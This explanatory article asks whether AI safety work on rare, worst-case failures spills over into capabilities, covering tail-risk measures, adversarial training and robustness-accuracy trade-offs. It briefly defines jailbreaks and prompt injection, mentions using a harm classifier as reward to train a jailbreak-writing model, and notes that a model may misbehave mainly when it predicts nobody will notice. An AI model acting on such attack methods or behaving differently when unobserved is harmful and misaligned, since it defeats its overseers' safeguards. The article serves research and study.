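# Worst-case and average-case robustness as a guide to which AI safety research feeds capabilities

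## What do worst-case robustness, average-case performance and capability spillover mean?

Some AI safety researchers hold that work on rare, adversarial or extreme failures of AI systems is less likely to make AI more capable than work on how well those systems handle typical inputs. If they are right, a researcher who wants to lower AI risks without speeding up AI development has a reason to work on those failures.

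Two projects might improve the same chatbot in different ways. One makes its everyday answers better, with clearer explanations and more code that runs. The other finds the one request, among many thousands, that gets the chatbot to give usable instructions for a weapon, and stops that reply. The first project helps nearly every user, and its methods would probably help the next chatbot too. Almost no user would notice the second project's fix, and people disagree about whether its methods could also make the next chatbot more capable.

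Such failures are easy to miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five small chatbots, all trained to refuse, on 313 harmful requests, without disguising the requests or trying to trick the models. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always picking its most probable next word. When the researchers instead drew 10,000 answers per request, with some randomness in the choice of words, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, also scored 1.6% on single answers but reached 64% after 10,000, a difference the single-answer test didn't show.

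Average-case performance is how well a system does on average over a stated distribution of typical inputs. Worst-case robustness is how well it does on the most damaging inputs within a stated set, such as those an attacker may choose. A tail failure is a failure that is rare under ordinary use, whether or not anyone provokes it. Rare failures can still matter. Angell and colleagues point out that a model that receives a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query, will produce about one harmful reply every day.

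### Average loss, worst-case loss and the tail

Machine learning researchers score outputs with a loss, a number that is larger the worse the output is. Write $L(\theta,x,y)$ for the loss of a model with internal settings $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. The average loss is an expectation over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

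Common inputs count for a lot in this number and rare ones for little. The worst-case loss ignores frequency altogether and takes the largest loss anywhere in a set $A$ of allowed cases:

$$\max_{(x,y)\in A}L(\theta,x,y)$$

Between them lies the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases. Its usual name is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and people in finance also call it expected shortfall. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) gives the version for a finite test. Sort the $N$ losses from largest to smallest, choose a fraction $\tau$, and average the top $\lceil\tau N\rceil$ of them (the brackets mean rounding up):

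$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau=\frac{1}{\lceil\tau N\rceil}\sum_{i=1}^{\lceil\tau N\rceil}L^{(i)}$$

With $\tau=1$ this is the plain average, and with $\tau=1/N$ it is the maximum. Notation varies. *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond* (2023) uses the share of cases left out, so a level of 0.9 means the worst 10%.

The table applies all three measures to invented losses on 100 test requests, of which 95 are ordinary, four are awkward and one is dangerous. The middle column shows the original chatbot after a project to improve its typical answers. The right-hand column shows the original chatbot after a project to improve its answer to the dangerous request instead.

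| | Original chatbot | Better typical answers | Dangerous answer fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of 95 ordinary requests | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Loss on each of 4 awkward requests | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss on 1 dangerous request | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Average loss | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Average over the worst 5% | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Worst-case loss | 25 | 25 | 5 |

The original chatbot's losses add up to 95 + 20 + 25 = 140, for an average of 1.40. The worst five losses are 25 and four 5s, so their average is 45/5 = 9. The work on typical answers cuts the overall average by more than a quarter but does not change either tail measure.

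Fixing the dangerous answer also lowers the average, by 0.20, because that request makes up 1% of the test. If it made up one request in a million, the same fix would lower the average by 0.00002, too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. The claim rests on this arithmetic, since the rarer a failure is, the less fixing it benefits someone who looks only at averages. But the arithmetic covers only the score, not whether the method used for the fix has other uses.

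Real models show the same pattern in a milder form. *SHARP* (2026) compared the social harms in language models' answers to 901 prompts. Two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had almost the same average risk scores, 0.46 and 0.45. Over the worst 5% of prompts, they scored 3.50 and 3.78, so Claude had a slightly better average but a worse tail. The gap in the tail is only about 8%, and a model can also get a low risk score by refusing to answer.

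Averages are also much easier to measure than maximums. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred or a few thousand random tests are enough to estimate an average but will not find a maximum. Their example is a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. To tell the two apart, someone has to search for the failure deliberately.

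### Accidents and attackers

Some rare failures happen by accident, without anyone trying to fool the system. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car, which might see a stop sign on a shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. They treat accidents like these and deliberate attacks as separate robustness problems, but suggest that training against attackers might also help with accidents.

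The right measure depends on how the bad inputs arise. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on when to assume that whatever can go wrong will, distinguishes being "optimized against" from drawing at random out of a space that contains some bad things. An attacker searches for the inputs that cause harm, so the right measure is a maximum, however rare those inputs are. When inputs are random, the frequency of bad cases matters, so an average over the tail is more suitable. The same failure can require both measures, because an attacker who learns of an input that turns up by chance once in ten million queries can submit it every time.

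An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or selected so that a model gets it wrong. The classic case is a photograph that a network misclassifies after changes too small for a person to see. Carlini and colleagues state the usual condition that the altered input $x'$ must lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$. For images, researchers often cap the change to each pixel at $\epsilon$. They keep the changes small so that the correct answer stays the same. In other settings the size of the change doesn't matter. For example, someone disguising malicious software only needs it to keep working and get past the filter.

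A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker may change and know, and what resources the attacker may use. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) sorts attacks in nearly this way, by knowledge of the system, limits on the changes and computing effort. A "white-box" attacker knows the model's full internals, while a "black-box" attacker can at most send queries and read the replies. Carlini and colleagues add the attacker's goal, since causing any mistake is easier than causing a particular one.

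Robustness figures measured under different threat models cannot be compared. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, gives the example of a hidden trigger planted during training and a printed patch that degrades performance immediately. The success rates of these two attacks measure different risks, so a figure such as "90% robust" is meaningful only if the attacker is specified.

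Attacks on chatbots and other language models mostly consist of text. The US standards agency NIST defines them in a glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the limits that the developer has placed on the model's answers. Prompt injection exploits the way applications join text from an untrusted source to instructions from a trusted one. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while doing a job for somebody else. This is a different threat model from jailbreaking, because the attacker controls only some of the material the model consults, not the user's message. Both direct and indirect prompt injection work because a language model takes in data and instructions through the same channel, and nothing reliably marks which is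 which.

### How adversarial training works

The standard way to build resistance to attack into a model is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated against it as training goes on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one minimisation wrapped around one maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

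Here $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner step is the attack, which holds the model fixed and searches $\mathcal{S}$ for the change that maximizes the loss. The outer step is training, which adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the inputs that the attack produced. The attack then starts again on the adjusted model.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This starts from a random allowed change, works out which direction raises the loss for each pixel, takes a small step that way, pulls back any pixel that has moved too far, and repeats. They used seven steps during training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 20 in their hardest test. To check whether the search was missing much worse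 attacks, they restarted it 100,000 times around individual images. The losses it reached were all close together, which is encouraging but can't rule out a cleverer attack. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues warned that other researchers had quickly broken most published defences.

The formula has a maximum inside an average, so it takes the worst change to each image and then averages over images. The usual test scores are also averages. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under attack within a stated threat model. A model with high robust accuracy can still fail every time on some rare type of image, so the score is evidence about how the model handles attacks and only indirect evidence about tail failures.

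*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes a middle course between average-case and worst-case robustness, in which a model may fail on a small fraction $\rho$ of the allowed changes around each input but must withstand the rest. Setting $\rho$ near zero makes this requirement close to the full worst case. The difference between average-case and worst-case work is therefore a matter of degree.

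### Ways in which robustness work could spill over

General capabilities are broadly useful abilities such as prediction, reasoning and planning, not skill in one application such as reading mammograms. Technical spillover happens when a method, dataset, feature or finding from safety work makes models more generally capable. Commercial spillover happens when safety work makes an AI product easier to sell or release without changing the model's capabilities.

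A filter that catches dangerous answers may allow a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, and the revenue may pay for a larger successor, but the filter does not improve the model's reasoning. The commercial effect depends on how much customers value reliability, and it may be small. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, some safety advances offer "minimal competitive edge", and rivals could share them as Boeing and Airbus share safety information.

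Robustness work could feed back into AI development by five routes:

- A developer could take over the technique. A training procedure, loss function or network design that someone invented to resist attacks might also improve ordinary training.
- Robust models might learn better features, meaning the internal patterns by which a network recognises things. Developers could then use such a model as the starting point for unrelated tasks.
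- The data could go into ordinary training sets. Inputs that people collected or generated in order to break one model may teach the next one something it lacked.
- A detector, a separate component that flags bad inputs or outputs and leaves the main model unchanged, could become a training signal. Once its verdict serves as a reward, it shapes whatever model is in training.
- Safer products could reach the market sooner. This route is commercial spillover, and the other four are technical.

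The detector route is the least obvious of these, but the mechanism already exists. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who use a classifier that judges whether an answer is harmful as the reward for training a second model to write jailbreaks. The same method could use a detector of faulty code or false statements to reward a model for working code or true statements.

Robustness researchers clearly produce the kinds of outputs that could spill over through the first three routes. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues called for robust representations, new and repurposed data, and better architectures, training methods and losses. Capabilities researchers would want much the same things, so they could in principle reuse this work, but only experiments can show how often that succeeds.

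### Two directions of influence

Capability progress may improve robustness, and robustness research may improve capability. People easily confuse these two claims because capability and robustness would rise together if either were true.

When Mądry and colleagues enlarged their networks while training them only on ordinary images, accuracy on ordinary images rose. So did resistance to simple one-step attacks, especially when the attacker could make only small changes. The more capable networks were therefore somewhat more robust, without any robustness research. The researchers also ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The resulting network classified 45.8% of images correctly under their 20-step attack, a large gain in robustness for its time, and 87.3% of ordinary images correctly. The same type of network could reach 95.2% on ordinary images with ordinary training, so the robustness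 method lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

Making the networks larger raised both accuracy and robustness, while the robustness method itself lowered accuracy. Someone who had seen only the first result might have plotted accuracy against robustness, found the two rising together, and wrongly concluded that robustness work makes networks more accurate. The second result doesn't settle whether the method can be reused, because it covers only one version of the method on one type of network in 2017. A later researcher could change the method and keep the useful part.

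The same caution applies to the capabilities correlation, the rank correlation across many models between a safety score and a general capability score. It is high when the models rank in nearly the same order on both. A high value suggests that developers who make models more capable will also get some of the safety property, but it does not show how research on that property would affect capability. A value near zero does not rule out spillover, since a useful technique that no developer has adopted yet does not affect any model's scores. When Carlini and colleagues called adversarial robustness "orthogonal to performance", they meant that a network can outperform people on ordinary images and do no better than guessing under attack. Methods that improve one of these scores may still improve the other.

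To show that robustness research can be reused to improve capabilities, someone has to take a technique, set of features, dataset or detector from that research and use it in training an ordinary model. They then have to check whether the model is more capable than it would have been if the same effort had gone into ordinary training.

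## Why might work on rare failures be harder to reuse for capabilities?

Work on rare failures may contribute little to capabilities for two main reasons. AI companies gain little on average from fixing such failures, so they have little use for methods that do nothing else. The fixes also tend to be specific to one kind of failure, which makes them less useful for training a general model. Both reasons rest more on argument and expert judgement than on experiments.

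### The comparison with computer security

Alignment research is, roughly, work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wanted to separate it from capabilities research. He doubted that anyone could sort projects one at a time by their effects, and instead proposed looking for two general properties, a focus on the worst case and a scientific approach. By a scientific approach, he mainly means trying to understand how a network works internally and not only how it behaves.

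Ngo observes that most machine learning research aims to improve average performance. Alignment researchers mainly want to prevent a model's worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare and may happen mostly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. The two kinds of work sometimes overlap, but he expects them to generally look fairly different.

Ngo compares this with computer security. Ideally, programmers would build security in from the start, and most software engineering would count as security work. In practice, building a secure system takes different skills from ordinary programming, and companies seldom build one unless some team has security as its main job. Ngo thinks AI developers face a similar pressure and tend to sacrifice worst-case performance for average-case performance.

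If the comparison holds, reuse should be uncommon. An engineer who closes a security hole in a banking app makes the app safer, but the repair doesn't make it faster or add a feature, and it rarely helps the makers of other apps write better features. Rare failures in AI are also hard to study, and a company that wants better everyday answers has easier ways to get them. Ngo points out that people who attack a model to expose its failures will find only those they are skilled enough to find, and that proving a model safe would take major breakthroughs, even in stating what to prove.

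Fixes for rare failures may also be narrow. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposed a common score for tools that help AI agents find hidden flaws in models. The researcher Fabien Roger commented that capability researchers often stack many small tricks, and that progress on one benchmark usually comes with progress on others. He expected an auditing tool, by contrast, to do very well on some flaws and badly on others, so that success might require a different trick for each part of the problem. Roger was making a prediction about auditing and did not measure robustness methods, but a tool that works only on particular flaws would offer little to someone who wants a better model overall.

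Concern with the worst case is older than Ngo's essay. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the main method for training chatbots on human ratings, had written about catastrophes and worst-case performance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had urged alignment researchers to adopt the "security mindset". *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds a reason to focus on the worst case, borrowed from cryptography. Cryptographers assume somebody is always listening in, though usually nobody is, because a solution for the hard case also works in easier ones.

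Ordinary developers might still be able to reuse work on rare failures, because a method that works against an opponent should also work without one. But it won't necessarily improve on the methods they already have. For example, encryption that defeats an eavesdropper also works on a letter that nobody wants to intercept, but it doesn't make the letter better written.

Ngo's conclusion is narrower than the claim about spillover. He treats a worst-case focus as a sign that research will help prevent misalignment, and he does not measure how much AI developers take from such research.

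### Ngo's table and his warning

Ngo combined his two properties in a table. Its columns run from average-case through "pessimistic" to worst-case research, and its rows run from engineering through the study of behaviour to the study of the thinking behind that behaviour. The explanations in brackets are additions to his table.

| | Average-case | Pessimistic-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
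| Engineering | Scaling (training larger models on more data) | RLHF (training on people's ratings of answers) | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science (how training procedures work) | Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | AI control (keeping a model safe to use even if it is trying to do harm) |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability (finding familiar concepts inside a network) | Mechanistic interpretability (working out a network's computations) | Agent foundations (the theory of agents with goals) |

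He defines capabilities research as work near the top-left corner and alignment research as work near the bottom-right, with a spectrum between them. He thinks most machine learning research is neither, because it improves performance only in narrow applications.

Adversarial robustness is in the top-right corner of Ngo's table, two steps from either end. Ngo put it in the engineering row because the best defences seem to him "fairly hacky and unprincipled", although he acknowledges a lot of rigorous science on adversarial examples. The table therefore gives only a partial reason to choose adversarial robustness, since the work focuses on worst cases but mostly lacks the scientific approach that Ngo also looks for.

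Ngo also warns that research is hard to classify by its effects. Great discoveries often connect distant subjects, as when physicists who studied the motions of the stars arrived at laws for objects on Earth. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. He gives five examples of alignment research that has advanced capabilities or plausibly will:

- RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, made language models more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks coherently.
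- Scalable oversight can catch misbehaviour, but developers will probably also need it to produce good training data. Ngo cites a study in which AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data with a rating of "flawless".
- Interpretability tools let people inspect a model's thinking. People can also use them to draw more capable behaviour out of the model, for example by adjusting its internal signals while it runs.
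- Methods for eliciting latent knowledge aim to bring out what a model knows but doesn't report. They might also help a model to use that knowledge, such as whatever DeepMind's AlphaFold has learned about how proteins fold.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept its work on agent foundations secret because its researchers thought the work could advance capabilities.

Four of these five are in the table, and only agent foundations is in the worst-case column. MIRI feared spillover from that work, whereas RLHF, which had a large effect, is next to scaling. The pattern fits the claim but is weak evidence for it, because Ngo picked the examples to illustrate a warning, not to compare the columns. He also already knew how useful RLHF had become when he decided where to put it in 2024.

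Ngo told the history of RLHF in more detail in *What just happened?* (2026), an account of how alignment researchers helped to advance AI. OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred answers from InstructGPT, a model trained with RLHF, to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. On Ngo's reading, the larger model was trained on example answers instead. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has also said that building a real chatbot required RLHF. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF if OpenAI had trained the model on good example conversations. Ngo finds this hard to reconcile with the InstructGPT result.

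RLHF is a strong example of safety work that fed capabilities, but it mainly improves typical answers. People rate the answers the model produces, and training moves the model towards the ones they like. This result is what we would expect if average-case work feeds capabilities.

Ngo has since given up on the label "alignment research", which he had set out to define. Commenting on Marks's proposal in August 2025, he defended the scientific half of his own scheme and argued that optimising a score leads researchers away from understanding. Marks agreed that a bad score is worse than none but thought that a carefully designed one could help. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026) lists "alignment research" among the terms that had become too vague or confused to think with. In *What just happened?*, Ngo reports trying to rescue the distinction between alignment and capabilities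 research and then dropping "alignment research" as a rallying cry, though he still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important.

Ngo thinks researchers can easily deceive themselves when they argue that a project will help safety more than capabilities. He compares such arguments to plans for selling out of a stock market bubble just before it bursts. The claim that work on rare failures won't speed up capabilities is an argument of this kind. It may be right in a particular case, but a researcher who wants to do the work anyway is badly placed to judge.

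### What Hendrycks and Woodside expected of robustness research

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside (2022) assessed robustness research more directly. In the fifth post of their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, they went through a list of safety problems and asked how much general progress in AI would help with each problem, and how much progress on the problem would help AI in general.

They thought that general progress barely helped with adversarial robustness. Even on MNIST, a very simple dataset of handwritten digits, no model matched human robustness. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have grown more capable, but that adversarial robustness is still not fully solved.

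Their answer on whether robustness work improves general capabilities depended on the kind of work. For images, they wrote that nearly all methods fail to improve general capabilities such as clean accuracy, and that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy dramatically. For text, they saw no marked improvement from automated attacks or from "virtual" ones, which typically alter the numbers that represent words inside the model. However, adversarial examples that people write in natural language did seem to improve general capabilities.

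The exception probably arises because human writers produce real language. To fool a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, an automated attack might scramble a few letters or swap in an odd synonym. A person might write "I can't say I was sorry I stayed to the end", which is ordinary English but hard to parse. A program that learns to read that sentence has learned something about English that it can also use on ordinary reviews. If this is right, the usefulness of the data depends on what the examples contain, and it matters little that they were written to cause failures.

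The exception counts against the simple version of the claim, because writing sentences to break a model is a search for damaging inputs, so worst-case work can also feed capabilities. The assessment also includes average-case work that is expected to contribute little to capabilities. Calibration research tries to make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, which researchers usually measure as an average over many answers. Hendrycks and Woodside expected it to leave capabilities unchanged by default, because many of the methods adjust a trained model's confidence without changing its accuracy.

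They seem to have judged research instead by whether it makes a model better at general tasks. They preferred research on honesty (whether a model says what it believes) to research on truthfulness, because a truthful model also needs accurate beliefs, and accuracy is a general capability. They advised calibration researchers not to use the Brier score as their main measure because it mixes calibration with accuracy. They expected anomaly detection to add little to capabilities because most of its methods don't change the main model. Research on hidden triggers in models seemed safe to them because the attacks are so specific.

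These judgements about robustness come from researchers who knew the field well but gave no figures to support them. They wrote in 2022, when attacks on text models were still weaker than attacks on image models. They also limited their list to problems where researchers could avoid spillover, so the favourable ratings can't show that worst-case work has less spillover than average-case work. A fair comparison would need a list chosen without regard to spillover.

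They also recorded the objection that robustness was "anticorrelated" with general capabilities, meaning that current methods made models worse at ordinary tasks. Researchers were gradually reducing this loss of performance. The loss discourages developers from using a method for either capabilities or safety, so robustness researchers try to remove it. As they succeed, they also remove one of the obstacles to reusing their methods for capabilities.

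### How much a rare failure can be worth

The argument about incentives has a simple mathematical core. Suppose that some type of request causes a failure and makes up a share $p$ of all requests. Let $\Delta_{\text{rare}}$ be the change in the success rate on those requests after a fix, and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ the change on all the others. The change in the overall success rate is

$$\Delta S=p\,\Delta_{\text{rare}}+(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{other}}$$

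If the fix affects nothing else, then $\Delta_{\text{other}}=0$. A success rate can rise by at most 1, from 0 to 1, so $\Delta S\le p$. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests, the largest possible gain is 0.001 percentage points, which would raise a 90% success rate to 90.001%.

Ordinary tests would not show the benefit of fixing a rare failure, so a company that chooses its research by average scores has almost no reason to pay for the fix.

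This limit applies to a single failure and to a measure that counts every mistake equally. A method that removed 1,000 separate failures, each as rare as this one, could raise the score by a percentage point. If people weighted mistakes by harm, a single rare failure could dominate the average. An answer that is a million times as harmful as an ordinary mistake and occurs once in 100,000 requests adds as much expected harm as ten ordinary mistakes in every request. But capability benchmarks mostly count right answers, so the limit applies to the scores their users would see.

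The limit also depends on the fix affecting nothing else, which is true of only some methods. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug once in 100,000 answers because it confuses milligrams with micrograms. One team adds a filter that blocks the dangerous answer, which raises the chatbot's overall success rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. Another team teaches the chatbot to keep track of units, which prevents the same dangerous answer and also improves its answers about physics and cooking. If that training raises success on other requests by half a percentage point, this side effect is about 500 times as large as the largest possible gain from the repair itself.

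Side effects can also be harmful, as with the eight-point loss of clean accuracy that Mądry and colleagues found. In both examples the effect on ordinary inputs is far larger than $p$, and its size and direction can't be predicted from the rarity of the original failure.

The arithmetic therefore supports the claim that companies that care about averages will not spend much on looking for rare failures. They could still have a use for a method that somebody else developed while looking. Their neglect could even make spillover matter more, because without the safety researcher's help, capabilities researchers might not have found a useful technique in an area they ignore for years.

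### Rare according to which distribution?

A reviewer of Ngo's essay on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the contrast between average and worst cases assumes some distribution to average over, and it isn't entirely clear which one Ngo means. The reviewer added that rare failures can have systematic causes.

How rare a failure is can depend heavily on the distribution of questions. The confusion over units might affect one answer in 100,000 among all users but one in 50 among nurses who ask about doses for children. If a company starts selling the chatbot to hospitals, the flaw is no longer rare, even though the model hasn't changed.

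The unit of counting matters too. Suppose an AI agent works through a job of 10,000 steps, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a mistake that ruins the job, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that the whole job fails is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.095$$

A failure that rarely shows up in tests of single steps ruins nearly one job in ten, so fixing it would raise the success rate on whole jobs by up to 9.5 percentage points, which any developer would want. Ngo's distinction still makes sense here, but the same fix counts as work on a rare failure when researchers score individual steps and as work on typical performance when they score whole jobs.

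The case for low spillover is also weaker when rare failures have systematic causes. There may be nothing to learn from a failure that is pure bad luck, but one that comes from a wrong rule the model has learned, such as treating two units as the same, reveals a fault that may affect many common answers in smaller ways. Correcting the rule could improve the model in general.

The reviewer suggested replacing "worst-case versus average-case" with "robust versus fragile". A fragile method is good enough when people can tolerate failures and correct the system after each one until they are satisfied with the results, but a robust method is necessary when they can't tolerate even one. This distinction depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can recover from it, so it doesn't require specifying a distribution. It also applies when an opponent will look for any remaining failures.

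This restatement leaves a weaker claim. The reviewer thinks robust methods are useful for both capabilities and alignment, but that fragile methods are often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. That gives safety researchers a good reason to work on robust methods, because others have less need to develop them. Developers may still use those methods, though, and their need for them can grow. A developer whose chatbot answers one question at a time can correct many mistakes after users complain, but a developer whose agents run 10,000-step jobs unattended has much more use for a method that prevents mistakes.

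## Does making a model robust cost it ordinary accuracy?

Making a model robust usually lowers its ordinary accuracy. Image classifiers that resist attack make more mistakes on ordinary images than similar unprotected ones, and language models trained to refuse harmful requests often reason less well afterwards. The loss depends heavily on the method, and researchers have been reducing it.

Losing ordinary accuracy discourages developers from adopting a robustness method, which would support the claim that robustness work contributes little to capabilities. How long this deters them depends on the cause of the loss. It will shrink as researchers improve datasets and training methods if it comes from small datasets or crude training, but no better method will remove it if it follows from the nature of the task.

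### A problem where the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which robustness costs accuracy even with unlimited data. A classifier has to guess a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It sees one strong clue, $x_1$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

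Each weak clue is a random number with variance 1, whose mean leans very slightly towards the correct label.

Suppose that $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. The strong clue alone gives 95% accuracy. A single weak clue has the right sign only about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign about 99.9% of the time, because its mean is 0.03 on the correct side of zero and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, which puts the mean three standard deviations from zero. A classifier built for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak clues.

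Suppose an attacker can change every clue by up to $\epsilon=2\eta=0.06$. Subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak clue moves its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, the mean it would have under the opposite label. The average is now wrong about 99.9% of the time. But a change of 0.06 can't turn $+1$ into $-1$, so a classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

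No cleverer classifier can escape this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with $\epsilon\ge 2\eta$.

The proof needs only two rates. Let $u$ be how often the classifier gives the wrong answer when the strong clue and the weak clues both come out as they should for the correct label. Let $v$ be how often it sides with the strong clue when the strong and weak clues conflict. On ordinary inputs the weak clues always come from the correct label's distribution, and the strong clue is wrong with probability $1-p$, so

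$$\text{clean error}=p\,u+(1-p)\,v\le\delta$$

After the attack the weak clues come from the wrong label's distribution. The classifier is then right if it sides with a correct strong clue, or if it goes against both kinds of clue when both are wrong:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=p\,v+(1-p)\,u$$

Following the strong clue when the clues conflict therefore causes errors on ordinary inputs but gives correct answers under attack. Because $p \ge \frac{1}{2}$, we have $(1-p)u \le \frac{p^2}{1-p}u$, so robust accuracy is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\big(pu+(1-p)v\big)$, which is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$.

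With $p=0.95$ the multiplier is 19:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |

A model with 99% clean accuracy fails at least 81% of the time under attack. The robust classifier gives up less than five points of clean accuracy, which is a much smaller loss, but a company that looks only at clean accuracy would see no benefit from accepting it.

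The result depends on the fragile clues being useful and on no clue being both perfectly reliable and safe from the attacker. The trade-off disappears when $p=1$.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real images. They trained simple linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the digit, but adversarial training did not. A classifier restricted to the more informative pixels was robust without adversarial training. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training reached 92.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.6% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255, to 86.5% with 4 steps and to 79.6% with 8. At 8 steps, mixing ordinary images into the training raised clean accuracy by about five points but lowered robust accuracy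 by about four.

Robust training takes away fragile clues that today's models may rely on for part of their accuracy, so it may make them less accurate even if a perfect classifier exists. One objection is that people seem to be both accurate and hard to fool. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile clues that people ignore.

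### Replies from data, training methods and theory

Other researchers have attributed some of the lost accuracy to limited data. Raghunathan and colleagues argued in 2019 and 2020 that adversarial training can reduce accuracy even when an accurate and robust model exists, because training on limited examples doesn't find that model. Carmon and colleagues (2019) added unlabelled images to the training data.

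RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists results for models tested with the same set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, a model trained with the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues has 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy. The model from Carmon and colleagues, which was trained on extra data, has 89.7% and 59.5%, even though its network has fewer layers. The extra data therefore seems to have improved both, but the two models also differ in other ways.

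TRADES, a training method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, makes the trade-off adjustable. They split a model's errors under attack into two groups: inputs that it already gets wrong, and inputs that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. The training formula has one term for each group:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

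Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, and $D$ measures how much an attack changes them. The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary images, and the second penalises answers that change under attack, whether or not they were correct. Raising $\beta$ puts more weight on stability and usually lowers clean accuracy. The TRADES model on RobustBench has 84.9% clean accuracy and 53.1% robust accuracy. Compared with the model from Mądry and colleagues, which has the same network design, it has about two points less clean accuracy and nine points more robust accuracy.

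If robustness trades off against ordinary accuracy, a developer who cares only about ordinary accuracy would set $\beta$ to zero, which turns TRADES back into ordinary training. The method would be worth reusing for capabilities only if a small penalty, or some variant of it, also improved ordinary accuracy.

A recent theoretical result gives more reason for optimism than the toy problem. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied classifiers that can draw boundaries of any shape between two classes. They proved that a robust classifier's boundary need not be far from the ideal one. As the attacker's budget $\epsilon$ shrinks, the distance shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or as fast as $\epsilon$ when the ideal boundary is regular enough. Earlier results on the incompatibility of robustness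 and accuracy concerned much simpler families of classifiers.

This bound limits the distance between boundaries but doesn't limit the share of wrong answers. A small shift can still make many correct answers wrong if many inputs lie close to the boundary, as nearly all of them do in the toy problem. In theory, then, robustness could reduce ordinary accuracy by a little or a lot, and we need measurements to find out which is true of real tasks.

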